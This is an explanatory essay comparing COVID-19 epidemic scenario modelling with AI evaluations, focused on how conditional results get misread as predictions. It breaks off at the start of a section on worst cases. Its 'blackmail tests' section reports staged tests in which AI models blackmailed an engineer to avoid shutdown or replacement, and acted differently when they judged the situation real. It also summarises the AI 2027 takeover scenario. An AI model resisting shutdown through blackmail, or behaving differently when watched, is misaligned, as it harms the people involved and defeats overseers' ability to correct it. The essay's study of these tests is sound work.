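# What COVID-19 epidemic modelling teaches about communicating uncertainty in AI evaluations

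## How epidemic models and AI evaluations reach governments

An epidemic model is a set of equations, or a computer simulation, that describes how an infection spreads through a population. Governments used such models throughout the COVID-19 pandemic to estimate how many people might fall ill, how many hospital beds they would need and what a lockdown might achieve. An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, or how it behaves, under set conditions. Officials now use evaluations of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, to judge whether these models could help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon.

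In both fields, specialists produce technical results with considerable uncertainty, and people without their training have to act on them. The pandemic left a long public record of how readers lost or misread that uncertainty. Much of the record is British, because a statutory inquiry in the UK took evidence from modellers, advisers and ministers. AI evaluation is younger and has no comparable record, so any claim that the same failures recur there needs its own evidence.

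The word "model" can cause confusion in this comparison. An epidemic model corresponds to an AI evaluation, since both are instruments, while an AI model is what the evaluation tests.

### How a transmission model works

The simplest transmission model sorts everybody into three groups: susceptible people, who can still catch the disease; infected people, who can pass it on; and recovered people, who can do neither. As Quanta Magazine's *The Hard Lessons of Modeling the Coronavirus Pandemic* (2021) explains, equations then describe how people move from one group to the next. Write S for the number of susceptible people, I for the number infected and N for the whole population. Then:

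new infections per day = β × I × S/N

recoveries per day = γ × I

Here β is the number of people an infected person would infect each day if everyone around them were susceptible, and γ is the share of infected people who recover each day. If people stay infectious for five days on average, γ is one fifth.

Dividing the first line by the second gives the reproduction number, R = (β/γ) × S/N, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. (Textbooks also use R for the recovered group, which is a separate quantity.) The epidemic grows when R is above 1 and dies out when R stays below 1. The Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, reserves R0 for the value at the start, when the entire population is susceptible, and Rt for the value at a later time t. R falls as people acquire immunity, which reduces S/N, and when people meet less often, which reduces β.

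In this simple model, the number of infected people grows at a rate of γ × (R − 1) per day. With R = 1.5 and a five-day infectious period (γ = 0.2), the rate is 10% a day and the number doubles about every seven days, so 1,000 infected people become about 16,000 after four weeks. With R = 1.25, doubling takes about two weeks, and the same 1,000 people become only about 4,000. A difference of 0.25 in R, which looks small on a chart, therefore produces a fourfold difference in the number of infected people within four weeks.

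In July 2020, Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote in his private notes that the prime minister, Boris Johnson, had "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times". Hallett (2025) quotes the notes in *Core decision-making and political governance*, the public inquiry's report on how ministers took their decisions.

Readers had to do the same arithmetic with published figures. On 31 July 2020 the UK government put R at 0.8 to 0.9 and, in *Government publishes changes to growth rates and R value*, said that new infections were shrinking by between 1% and 4% a day. Infections halve in about 17 days at 4% a day, but take more than two months at 1%. The government also warned that there were early signs of the values rising, and that the data reflected the situation a few weeks earlier. This delay is inherent in the method, because infected people take time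 to develop symptoms, reach hospital or die.

Most COVID-19 models add to the basic three groups an "exposed" group for people who have caught the virus but cannot yet pass it on, and many also divide the population by age or region. By 2021, according to the official methodology note *Reproduction number (R) and growth rate*, the UK estimate of R drew on several types of model. Some were compartmental models like the one above, one simulated individual people, and others worked back from daily case counts. Because the models differed in both structure and data, they gave different values of R for the same week. Prospect's *What exactly is the R number and how useful is it* explains that R, unlike the strength of gravity, emerges from particular models and varies from town to town with how people behave.

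### Four kinds of output

Epidemic models yield several sorts of number, and much of the trouble in the pandemic came from mixing them up.

A *forecast* states what is likely to happen, and anyone can later score it against what did happen. An example is a prediction of how many COVID-19 patients US hospitals will admit in the week after next. In *A consensus of evidence*, Medley (2022), co-chair of the UK government's group of epidemic modellers, says such forecasts can reach only one or two generations of transmission ahead. Most of the people who will enter hospital in the next fortnight have already caught the virus, so the forecast depends mainly on the course of the disease. Further ahead, it depends on how people will behave, which he thinks nobody can predict accurately.

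A *scenario projection* is a model's estimate of what would happen under stated assumptions, and it is valid only under those assumptions. For example, it might estimate the number of intensive care admissions if ministers bring in new restrictions next month. Modellers usually run several scenarios side by side. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub typically took two uncertain factors, such as vaccine uptake and the transmissibility of a new variant, set each at two levels, and projected all four combinations.

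A *reasonable worst-case scenario* is a planning figure for the worst that could realistically happen if no countermeasures were taken. In autumn 2020, four British modelling groups ran scenarios to help develop a new one for the government's winter planning.

A *counterfactual estimate* is a model's estimate of what would have happened had a past decision been different, such as how many people would have died in England's first wave had the lockdown of 23 March 2020 begun a week earlier. Medley says there is clear evidence that the same restrictions, introduced sooner and kept for as long, would have prevented more deaths in that wave, but adds that a smaller first wave would have made later waves more likely and larger. His group never agreed on a figure because it spent its time on the next decision. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so people have to rely on the model when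 judging whether to trust a counterfactual estimate.

The distinctions were less clear in practice. From September 2020 the British group issued "medium-term projections", which extended current trends three to six weeks ahead, assuming that transmission would not change. Medley calls these a mixture of prediction and scenario, and says they generally proved reliable as quantitative forecasts. Yet *Chapter 5* of the UK chief medical officers' technical report on the pandemic, updated in 2023, tells future advisers that "modelling is not forecasting". If the people closest to the work used these terms so loosely, ministers were unlikely to distinguish between them.

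### From the modelling teams to ministers

Most of the UK's modellers worked in universities, including Imperial College London, the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, Warwick and Exeter. Some other countries, including Denmark and the Netherlands, brought modellers into government instead. The British teams took their results to SPI-M-O, the operational arm of the Scientific Pandemic Influenza Group on Modelling, where they compared and challenged one another's work and agreed a written statement. SPI-M-O's September *Consensus statement on COVID-19* (2020) explains that the group did not rely on any single model because the teams used different data and different mathematics, and every data source was uncertain. Medley describes the statements as the members' science, written up largely "by civil servants for civil servants".

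SPI-M-O reported to the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), the government's main source of scientific advice in the pandemic. SAGE met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022 and considered the modelling alongside evidence from virology, clinical medicine and behavioural science. Angela McLean, who co-chaired SPI-M-O with Medley, attended 89 of those meetings. In her witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), she says her role included presenting SPI-M-O's statements and papers to SAGE. SAGE then recorded an agreed view in its minutes. Vallance chaired the meetings with Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, and both briefed the prime minister in person.

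A figure from a university team went through a group statement, a set of minutes and a spoken briefing before it reached the person who had to decide. Officials from government departments also observed SAGE meetings and reported back to their own offices. SAGE heard little back from decision-makers. All contact between them ran through Vallance and Whitty, who, as Hallett records, were scrupulous about not passing on ministers' discussions. One adviser told the inquiry that his group's advice often seemed to vanish "into a black hole".

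The government did send requests to the modellers. They came at first from the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the government's standing emergency staff, and from May 2020 from a Covid-19 Taskforce in the Cabinet Office. The requests strongly affected the results, because a transmission model has to assume something about future policy. Until about January 2021 the modellers often had to guess what the government might be willing to do. John Edmunds of the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine told the inquiry that SPI-M-O was slow to model lockdowns in detail in early March 2020 because it was unclear to him that such measures were politically acceptable. Vallance thought many of the government's questions were too detailed for the evidence to answer. Matters improved once McLean began to attend the taskforce's meetings regularly and two modellers joined it part-time.

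Officials published a weekly estimate of R from May 2020 until April 2022, and by 2021 the procedure was settled. Each modelling group submitted its own estimates. Government statisticians queried any odd ones with the modellers, combined the rest into a single range, giving each model equal weight, and rounded the ends of the range outwards to one decimal place. A committee of specialists then agreed the range and commentary, and the head of the UK Health Security Agency approved both for publication. Where cases were few or clustered in one place, the published table carried a warning that the estimate was not robust enough to guide policy on its own.

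SAGE's own papers were slower to appear. The government released a first batch on 20 March 2020 but did not release the minutes of all meetings until 29 May, four months after the first meeting. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had separate advisory groups that reinterpreted SAGE's output for their own ministers, and each eventually acquired its own models.

The American route involved fewer committees and more file sharing. In April 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst created the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* describes it as a standardised collection of short-term forecasts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths that anyone can download for free. More than 50 research groups contributed. The hub combined their forecasts into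 a single projection, called an ensemble, and the CDC used the results in its official communications, according to *Auditing the fairness of the US COVID-19 forecast hub's case prediction models*.

The separate Scenario Modeling Hub followed in December 2020 for questions about the months ahead. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) describes its procedure. State and federal health officials helped choose the questions, and between four and nine teams then ran the agreed scenarios independently. The coordinators combined the results, and the hub sent a report to the health agencies and posted the projections on a public website. The cycle took five weeks on average, from fixing the scenarios to releasing the projections. Two rounds directly informed the September 2022 decision to recommend updated booster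 vaccines for a wide range of ages.

### How evaluators test AI models

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, divides safety evaluations into those that examine only a model's outputs and those that examine what people can do with the model. For example, a chatbot may be able to recite a fact about a pathogen, but this may not help a would-be attacker who could have found the fact online.

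The oldest and cheapest method is the question benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. The evaluator puts every question to the model and reports the share it gets right. Two well-known examples are GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and WMDP, which covers knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction. A benchmark is quick to repeat and makes it easy to compare models, but scores can easily rise without any improvement in the underlying ability. CSET notes that developers may tune a model to do well on a particular test, and that the questions may already have been in the model's training data.

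Long agent tasks come closer to real work. The evaluator gives the model a computer, some tools and a goal, such as repairing a faulty program or finding a way into a simulated network, and lets it take as many steps as it needs. A script or an expert then judges the outcome. To put tasks of very different sizes on one scale, evaluators time skilled people on the same tasks and fit a curve showing how the model's success rate changes with the time people took. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50%. At that rate, a time horizon of four hours means that the model has about an even chance of succeeding at tasks that take a skilled person four hours. People often misread it as meaning that the model can work unattended for four hours.

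Results on agent tasks depend heavily on elicitation, the effort evaluators put into getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools and repeated attempts. Two teams can therefore reach very different conclusions about how capable the same model is.

Unlike the previous two methods, uplift trials involve human users. They compare how well people do a task with and without access to the model. The design comes from medicine, where trials face the same difficulties because people vary. CSET cites a 2024 trial at the research organisation RAND in which participants planned a hypothetical biological attack. Differences in their expertise explained more of the variation in how well they planned than access to a language model did. Red-teaming is a closely related method in which testers try to persuade or trick a model into bypassing its safeguards.

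Evaluators use staged tests of behaviour to study what a model will do, and the other methods mostly to study what it can do. They build a fictional situation, such as a company whose email the model can read, and include a temptation, such as a chance to switch off the software that monitors the model or to hide a mistake from its user. They then watch what the model does over many runs. An obvious weakness is that the model may recognise the situation as a test.

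### Who runs the tests and who sees the results

Developers run most of the tests on their own models, partly because several have published safety policies saying they will add safeguards when a model reaches certain levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds. Only testing can show whether a model has reached one. Unlike an epidemiologist, who has no stake in the virus, a developer owns the model it tests and hopes to sell access to it. The developer also usually decides which results to publish.

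Three outside bodies come up repeatedly. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government and tests frontier models before and after release, using access that companies grant voluntarily. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, uses a longer name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently for the same body. According to the story, officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. METR, a non-profit research organisation in California, specialises in long agent tasks and is the main source of time-horizon estimates.

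Officials learn of the results by several routes. The most regular is the system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's test results and risks at release. System cards are public and often very long. Some developers also write risk reports, in which they use the test results and the safeguards to argue for a conclusion about how much danger remains. The government institutes and METR publish reports of their own. Developers and institutes also share a good deal in private briefings to ministers, civil servants and security agencies. No adviser in Vallance's position receives all this information, so two officials may form their views of the same model from quite different documents.

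Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, added a secret route in the United States by setting up a classified government assessment of AI models' cyber capabilities. A model that reaches the classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government then asks its developer for access for up to 30 days before the first release to selected partners. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert in a position to catch mistakes. She would bring in federally funded research centres as independent assessors and leave the final decision with the agencies. Separately, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House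 had still not released a voluntary testing framework it had finalised in August. Outsiders could check SAGE's minutes after the four months they were kept private out of habit, but they may never be able to check a classified benchmark in that way.

### What somebody can count afterwards

Epidemic forecasters predict quantities that somebody later counts. If a team forecasts 10,000 hospital admissions for a given week, it can compare that number with the admissions hospitals report. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* (Kerr, Borchering and colleagues, 2025) describes the software that many modelling hubs now share. Its standard layout has one folder for predictions and another for the observed figures.

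This advantage has limits. Predictions can be scored only while observed figures are still being collected, and Howerton and colleagues had to end their evaluation in March 2023 because their source of those figures was no longer available. Scenario projections are harder to score than forecasts, since a miss may mean that the model was poor or that the assumed conditions never came about. To separate the two, the same team tested the models only on the scenarios and weeks closest to what had happened, which left 31% of the total.

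An AI evaluation measures performance in a test. Even an exact, reproducible score may leave an official's question open, because the official wants to know about a risk in the world. CSET calls what evaluators measure proxies for that risk. Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of virology questions correctly, more than most specialists would. To draw conclusions about biological attacks from that score, someone would also have to establish whether the model can supply a sound laboratory protocol, and whether an untrained person would get further with it than with a search engine. They would then need to know whether the person could carry out the protocol at a bench, whether the released product's safeguards would hold, and whether anybody with access means harm. An uplift trial bears on some of these questions and red-teaming on another. Intelligence agencies have to assess whether anybody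 means harm, since no test of the model can establish that.

AI evaluators have no equivalent of weekly hospital admissions against which to check their judgements of risk. If no attack happens, the evaluators who judged the risk to be high may have been wrong, but the safeguards may also have worked, or nobody may have tried.

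## When a "what if" scenario is read as a prediction

Every scenario projection describes what would happen if certain assumptions held. During the pandemic, many readers ignored the assumptions and read the projected numbers as predictions. When the predicted outcomes did not occur, these readers concluded that the modellers had been wrong.

### From "if" to "will"

A scenario gives P(outcome | assumptions), the probability of an outcome given that the assumptions hold, whereas a forecast gives P(outcome), with no condition. Gerlee, Thorén and Saxne Jöud (2024) make the same distinction in *Evaluation and communication of pandemic scenarios*, but acknowledge that it isn't sharp, because every model relies on assumptions.

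To turn scenarios into a forecast, somebody has to judge how likely each set of assumptions is and weight the scenarios accordingly. If A, B and C are three sets of assumptions that between them cover every possibility, then:

P(outcome) = P(outcome | A) × P(A) + P(outcome | B) × P(B) + P(outcome | C) × P(C)

The same weighting gives an expected number of deaths. The figures in this example are invented.

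| Assumption | Deaths if it holds | Chance that it holds | Deaths × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 500,000 | 5% | 25,000 |
| Voluntary measures | 100,000 | 35% | 35,000 |
| Lockdown | 40,000 | 60% | 24,000 |
| Expected deaths | | | 84,000 |

The figure of 84,000 does not appear in any of the three scenarios. Suppose the country locks down and 40,000 people die, exactly as the modellers projected for a lockdown. Anyone who read the top row as the forecast will say that the modellers overestimated deaths by a factor of more than twelve. Ignoring the top row would also be a mistake, because it accounts for almost a third of the expected deaths despite its 5% chance.

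Readers of a scenario need probabilities for any assumptions they don't control. A minister choosing between voluntary measures and a lockdown can compare the scenarios for each without knowing how likely he is to choose either. But he needs probabilities for facts that nobody controls, such as how deadly a new variant is, because he has to decide before those facts are known. A hospital manager planning for next month, who doesn't set the policy, needs probabilities for the policy as well.

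### Report 9

Some of the pandemic's most quoted numbers came from a scenario that the modellers themselves called unlikely. On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London released *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), which soon became known as Report 9. The team simulated individual people in Great Britain and the United States, assigned them to households, schools and workplaces, and modelled how the infection would spread between them under different policies.

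The "unmitigated" scenario assumed that governments did nothing and nobody changed their behaviour. With R0 at 2.4, the simulated virus infected 81% of the population. The team put the infection fatality ratio, the share of infected people who die, at 0.9%. Great Britain has roughly 65 million people, so multiplying the three figures gives about 470,000 deaths. The simulation, which modelled age groups in detail, gave 510,000 deaths for Great Britain and 2.2 million for the United States.

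The "mitigated" scenario assumed that people with symptoms stayed at home, their households went into quarantine and the over-70s cut their contacts. In the model, these measures halved the deaths, but about 250,000 people in Great Britain and 1.1 to 1.2 million in the United States would still have died even if every patient could be treated. Hospitals could not have treated every patient, because demand for beds would have been at least eight times their emergency capacity.

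The team then modelled suppression, in which the whole population cut its contacts on and off for two years. With schools and universities also closing, and R0 still at 2.4, modelled British deaths ranged from 8,700 to 39,000, depending on how early each round of measures began. Across all its policies and values of R0, the report gave British totals from 5,600 to 550,000, so treating any one of them as "the Imperial prediction" meant ignoring the rest.

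The report's wording made it easier to read the scenario as a prediction. It did put "unlikely" in brackets before the unmitigated result, and it said elsewhere that people would very probably change their behaviour without being told to. But it also said "we would predict" 510,000 deaths, where only "would" marks the figure as conditional. Two days later, a headline in the American trade publication Healthcare Purchasing News (2020) gave the 2.2 million American deaths as a plain prediction.

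Critics later called the unmitigated scenario alarmist. In his evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, Ferguson (2023) replies that modellers always include a case with no intervention because they need a baseline to measure the benefit of acting. He adds that doing nothing would probably have caused more deaths than the scenario showed, since its fatality ratio assumed that patients could get hospital treatment. His team left out spontaneous changes in behaviour because nobody had a tested model of them. A colleague, Steven Riley, did include them in a model that SAGE considered on the day Report 9 came out, and arrived at 400,000 to 1.7 million deaths. Riley also assumed that the virus would become four to five times deadlier once hospitals were full.

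Ferguson describes the aim of Report 9 as teaching, but he concedes that its conclusion, that suppression was the only viable strategy, clearly proposed a policy. Gerlee and colleagues call projections used in this way "narrative devices", meant to get people to act. A frightening projection has served its purpose if it persuades people to stay at home and the projected deaths do not occur. This is a reasonable defence of the modellers, but it also means that readers need to know whether a number is meant to inform or to persuade.

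On 25 March 2020, two days after the lockdown began, Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that UK deaths were now unlikely to exceed 20,000. Some American commentators took this as a retreat from half a million. The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction (2020) checked the news report behind one such article and found that it did not seem to support the claim. The lower figure assumed that the restrictions stayed in place, which the half-million figure did not. It was also much closer to a forecast than anything in Report 9, and it was wrong, because the UK had recorded around 40,000 deaths by the end of June. The death totals in the suppression scenarios were also too low, which Ferguson attributes to the UK starting suppression later than any of them assumed.

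Officials could also make the opposite mistake and be too calm about a scenario that described current policy. In early March 2020 the government planned to mitigate the epidemic, so the mitigated scenario's assumptions were likely to hold, which made it close to a forecast. Yet Ferguson felt that officials were treating it as something that would probably not happen. At the SAGE meeting of 10 March he asked the people from Number 10 whether they knew what 4,000 to 6,000 deaths a day would feel like. His statement reproduces an email from later that day with the same warning, so his account is not just hindsight.

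### Omicron and the scenarios nobody asked for

The argument came back in December 2021 with the Omicron variant. On 27 November SPI-M-O asked Imperial for emergency work within two days, and on 6 December the team sent its first set of epidemic scenarios. The scenarios varied in how fast Omicron spread and how far it escaped existing immunity, but all assumed it was as severe as Delta, the variant it was replacing. On that assumption, most of the scenarios that fitted the growth seen so far led to at least 28,000 extra deaths by June 2022. Ferguson says his team flagged severity as a key uncertainty and told the government's advisers that they could scale hospital admissions and deaths in proportion, halving them if Omicron turned out half as severe.

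Groups at Warwick and at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) reached broadly similar results. When SAGE's papers came out later that month, Fraser Nelson, then editor of the Spectator, summed up their range as 200 to 6,000 deaths a day, depending on further government restrictions. Nelson recounts in *My Twitter conversation with the chairman of the Sage Covid modelling committee* that analysts at JP Morgan had noticed the severity assumption in the LSHTM study. He publicly asked Medley, SPI-M-O's co-chair, about it.

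Medley's answers caused the row. According to City A.M.'s *Modellers exclude South Africa data indicating Omicron is milder than Delta variant*, he wrote that scenarios interested decision-makers only if they called for a decision, and that he and his colleagues "model what we are asked to model". Several journalists read this as an admission that the modellers had left out the good news to frighten ministers. In *New approach needed to avoid Covid data disputes and modelling misunderstanding*, Sam Freedman of the Institute for Government, a think tank, called the reaction an unfortunate misunderstanding, deliberate or not, but thought that Medley's tweets had been easy to misread. Medley and other modellers replied in a joint article that the worst case gets the most attention but is only one of many futures they consider. A House of Commons committee also questioned him in a special session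 on statistics and modelling.

For restrictions, Medley was describing normal practice. Several slides that LSHTM prepared for the group have the heading "Requested control measures", and it is reasonable for a government to say which measures it wants to compare. Severity is different, because no minister could choose it. A minister deciding whether to close pubs over Christmas needed to know how likely it was that Omicron was mild. Leaving the mild case out of a set of scenarios does not make it less likely, and amounts to dropping a term from the sum in the formula above without telling the reader.

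In the modellers' defence, nobody could have supplied a reliable weight. As late as 22 December, SPI-M-O found it extremely difficult to estimate Omicron's severity, because the figures depended on patients' age, vaccination and past infections, and few older people had yet reached hospital. It was therefore natural to assume that Omicron was as severe as Delta. But when every scenario makes the same assumption, it starts to look like a finding, and adding a line for a variant half as severe would have taken little work. By 19 December, SPI-M-O's chairs were already summarising further runs that varied Omicron's characteristics, and explaining what readers could and could not infer from them.

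The government kept to its "Plan B" measures, announced on 8 December, and did not order a lockdown. Hospital admissions with Omicron peaked at about 2,900 a day in January 2022. Ferguson had told the Guardian on 10 December that a peak of 2,000 to 3,000 was possible, and that something like Plan B might be enough in that case.

### What ministers understood

Hallett's inquiry report of November 2025 finds that ministers did not understand the difference between forecasts and scenario modelling, and that people often mistook scenarios for forecasts. Whitty, the chief medical officer, told the inquiry that the scenarios had never been presented as predictions but were "often interpreted as predictions". The report's main example is from autumn 2020, when draft worst-case scenarios became part of the public case for England's second lockdown. The press and some politicians then attacked the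 modellers because events had not matched the scenarios.

This happened even though SPI-M-O wrote explanatory papers for ministers and McLean, its co-chair, briefed journalists on technical points. Matthew Keeling, a modeller at Warwick, saw fault on both sides, because politicians asked questions that no model could answer and modellers struggled to explain the subtleties. An adviser in Scotland noticed that stressing uncertainty went against the habits of government, which often prefers a single best prediction. It is hard to get a single prediction from a set of scenarios except by picking one of them.

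Ferguson is less critical of ministers. He thinks that advisers generally explained the limits of long-term scenarios well inside government, with the second lockdown as a possible exception, and that the real problem was in public, where some newspapers would take the highest number on any graph and call it a prediction. But he says he never met or corresponded with a minister during the pandemic, so his evidence on what they understood is second-hand. The inquiry heard from far more people, but the witnesses Hallett quotes on this point are scientists, and a politician who shows an alarming chart at a press conference may understand what it assumes. The finding that scenarios were misused is better supported than the finding about what ministers understood.

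Hallett recommends a short training module on modelling for decision-makers and officials, ready for use at the start of an emergency. The training would probably help with the definitions, but it would not have settled the Omicron dispute, which concerned the choice of scenarios to model.

### Can a scenario ever be wrong?

Critics of the lockdowns think this defence lets modellers off too lightly, because if a modeller can answer every miss by saying "that was only a scenario", no result will ever count against the model. A forecast can at least be checked against what happens. In July 2021 Ferguson said on television that it was "almost inevitable" that the UK would reach 100,000 cases a day. Cases peaked at a little over 60,000 and then fell, and he has since called the remark ill-advised.

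Quinn, Connolly and colleagues (*What Lessons can Be Learned From the Management of the COVID-19 Pandemic?*, 2025) develop this objection. All of them had criticised some part of the pandemic response at the time, and they present the article as opinion. They argue that modellers mostly described what would happen without the policies. Once governments adopted the policies, nobody could check these scenarios, which made them "non-falsifiable". Later studies credited lockdowns with saving lives by comparing the real death toll with the same unchecked scenarios, which looks circular.

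The critics also name two cases where predictions could be checked against what happened. One is Sweden, which imposed fewer restrictions than its neighbours. Researchers using Imperial's model had estimated 34,895 first-wave deaths there if the whole population kept its distance, the scenario the critics consider closest to what Swedes did. Sweden had reported 5,741 deaths by the end of July 2020. The other is Omicron, for which they say the predictions were 20 times too high.

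The Swedish gap is large, and something was clearly wrong. The two death tolls cannot show whether the model was at fault or the distancing it assumed didn't match what Swedes did voluntarily. Ferguson prefers to cite Bulgaria, which had largely lifted its restrictions by autumn 2020 and then lost 0.25% of its population in two months, but neither country followed the scenario modelled in Report 9.

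The factor of 20 for Omicron seems to come from comparing the top of the range, 6,000 deaths a day, with an actual peak of roughly 300. No modeller had presented 6,000 as the expected figure. But the modellers cannot claim the bottom of the range as a success either, because the lowest figures assumed restrictions that ministers never imposed.

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub answered the objection better by testing its scenarios in a way that separated wrong assumptions from wrong models. It could do this because it had written down many of its assumptions beforehand as quantities that would later be measured. For example, one scenario might assume that vaccine coverage would reach 70%, and another that it would reach 80%.

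Howerton and colleagues first checked whether reality had fallen between the scenarios' high and low assumptions. The 14 published rounds contained 28 such pairs of assumptions. Only 19 could be checked, partly because nobody had good data on how well people complied with restrictions, and reality fell inside 14 of the 19. The team then excluded the weeks after an unforeseen variant reached half of US infections, which removed 79 of 400 weeks. For the remaining weeks, they scored the models only on the scenario closest to events, or on two scenarios when they could not choose between them.

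The scenarios stayed close to reality for an average of 22 weeks (median 16) before an unforeseen variant overtook them. Omicron invalidated one round's assumptions so suddenly that the hub cancelled the round before releasing it. With the Delta variant, in summer 2021, the models themselves failed. Two rounds had assumed a range for Delta's transmissibility that contained the true value, but the projections still missed both the timing and the size of the wave, so calling them "only scenarios" doesn't excuse the error.

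The scores were mixed. Each team gave a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the outcome 95 times in 100 if the assumptions hold. The share of outcomes that fall inside the range is called coverage. The hub's combined projection had coverage of 79% for cases, 80% for hospital admissions and 78% for deaths, while a typical single model had only 40% to 42%. The paper's abstract describes coverage as "near target", which is generous, since a range that should miss one time in twenty was missing about one time in five. The combined projection did beat a simple assumption that things would stay as they were, but it correctly identified only about a quarter of the periods when numbers rose.

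The team lists several weaknesses in the method. Choosing the nearest scenario afterwards makes the models look better than they should, because a forecaster gets only one attempt. With perfect sorting, the scenarios closest to reality should also have scored best, but they did so in only 57% of comparisons. In the rest, projections were sometimes right for the wrong reasons. The team suggests that rerunning the models later with the true assumptions might be a fairer test.

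A scenario can be shown to be wrong if its assumptions are stated in measurable terms. Report 9's unmitigated scenario can never be tested directly, but researchers can check its assumptions. Ferguson reports that later studies put the first-wave fatality ratio at about 1%, against the assumed 0.9%. He also says that the virus spread faster than his team had assumed, with R0 nearer 3, and that about 3% of infected people needed hospital care, against an assumed 4.4%. He is assessing his own work, though he reports errors in both directions.

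### The blackmail tests

The result of a staged test of an AI model, like a scenario projection, holds only for the situation the testers have built. The best-known staged tests come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

In May 2025 Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 described a test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It had access to emails implying that an engineer would soon replace it with another AI system, and that this engineer was having an affair. Anthropic instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Even when the emails said that the replacement shared its values, the model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs. Anthropic explained that it had designed the test to leave the model only two options, blackmail or accepting replacement. When the model had more options, it tended to prefer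 gentler ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge.

A month later Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which put 16 models from several developers through similar tests. In the main test, an executive who was having a secret affair planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The researchers thought this showed that models from different companies could choose to do harm without being asked to, and they advised caution about giving such models access to sensitive information with little supervision. They said they knew of no case of this in real use. They had deliberately forced a choice between failure and harm, and acknowledged that giving the model so many convenient clues might have pushed it towards the expected ending.

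The 96% figure is therefore the probability of blackmail given this particular situation. To forecast how often models will blackmail people, we would have to multiply it by the chance that such a situation arises, and then do the same for every other situation in which a model might blackmail someone. The study does not estimate those chances. Suppose, using invented figures, that people have five billion conversations with AI models a week and that one in 100 million resembles the test. That makes 50 such situations and about 48 blackmail attempts a week. The rate per conversation would be tiny, so a newspaper that reported 96% as the overall rate of blackmail by AI models would be wildly wrong, but 48 attempts a week would still be a serious problem.

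Even within the test, the result depended on whether Claude Opus 4 concluded that the situation was real. In one version, the researchers asked it to consider that question first. It chose blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in fewer than 7% of the runs where it concluded that it was in a test.

The press stated the condition less fully than the original source, much as it had with Report 9. TechCrunch reported in a May 2025 headline that Anthropic's new model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline, which sounds like something that had happened at the company. The BBC's headline said the system resorted to blackmail if told it would be removed, a much broader condition than the test's. Both articles explained further down that this was a test, and the BBC's reported that the model had been given only two choices. Someone who read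 only the headline would have seen a general claim about how the model behaves.

There is less evidence about how officials interpreted the blackmail figures. No inquiry has asked them, so there is no equivalent of Hallett's finding about ministers. Some government scientists have argued against reading too much into such work. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared research on scheming by AI models with the old claims that apes had learned language, and criticised the use of anecdotes and the lack of control conditions. On present evidence, the failure has recurred in headlines, but nobody has shown that ministers have repeated it.

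The comparison with epidemics is also limited. The blackmail tests were meant to find out whether a behaviour could occur, and one clear case is enough to show that, without any weights. In this respect they are closer to a car crash test, which measures the injuries given a crash. People don't mistake a crash test for an estimate of how often cars crash, because they already have a rough idea of that. Most readers have no such background knowledge about AI models, and the test result is the only number they have.

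### AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario written as a story. The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. It describes, month by month, AI systems taking over AI research during 2027. The story has two endings. In one, the companies race ahead and AI kills humanity, and in the other they slow down and people keep control. US Vice-President JD Vance said in a May 2025 interview that he had read it.

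Readers of AI 2027 had better reasons than most to take its scenario as a forecast. AI 2027 has a year in its title, presents its story as a best guess and was published with numerical forecasts. But a story is a long chain of assumptions. If it has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has about an 11% chance of happening (0.8^10). A story can therefore be the most likely one its authors can describe and still probably not happen. Kokotajlo's median date at the time was 2028, and some of his co-authors expected later dates.

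When he later pushed back his estimates, the Guardian reported in January 2026 that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. He had mainly revised his forecast of when AI systems would be able to do certain kinds of work. Humanity's destruction occurred in only one of the story's two endings, so it still depended on what companies and governments chose to do.

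## Worst cases and risks that cannot be ruled out

A government preparing for an epidemic needs to know what is likely and how bad it could get. British officials use a reasonable worst-case scenario to describe how bad it could get. They did this before COVID-19, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* tabulates examples from the national risk assessments of 2014, 2016 and 2019.

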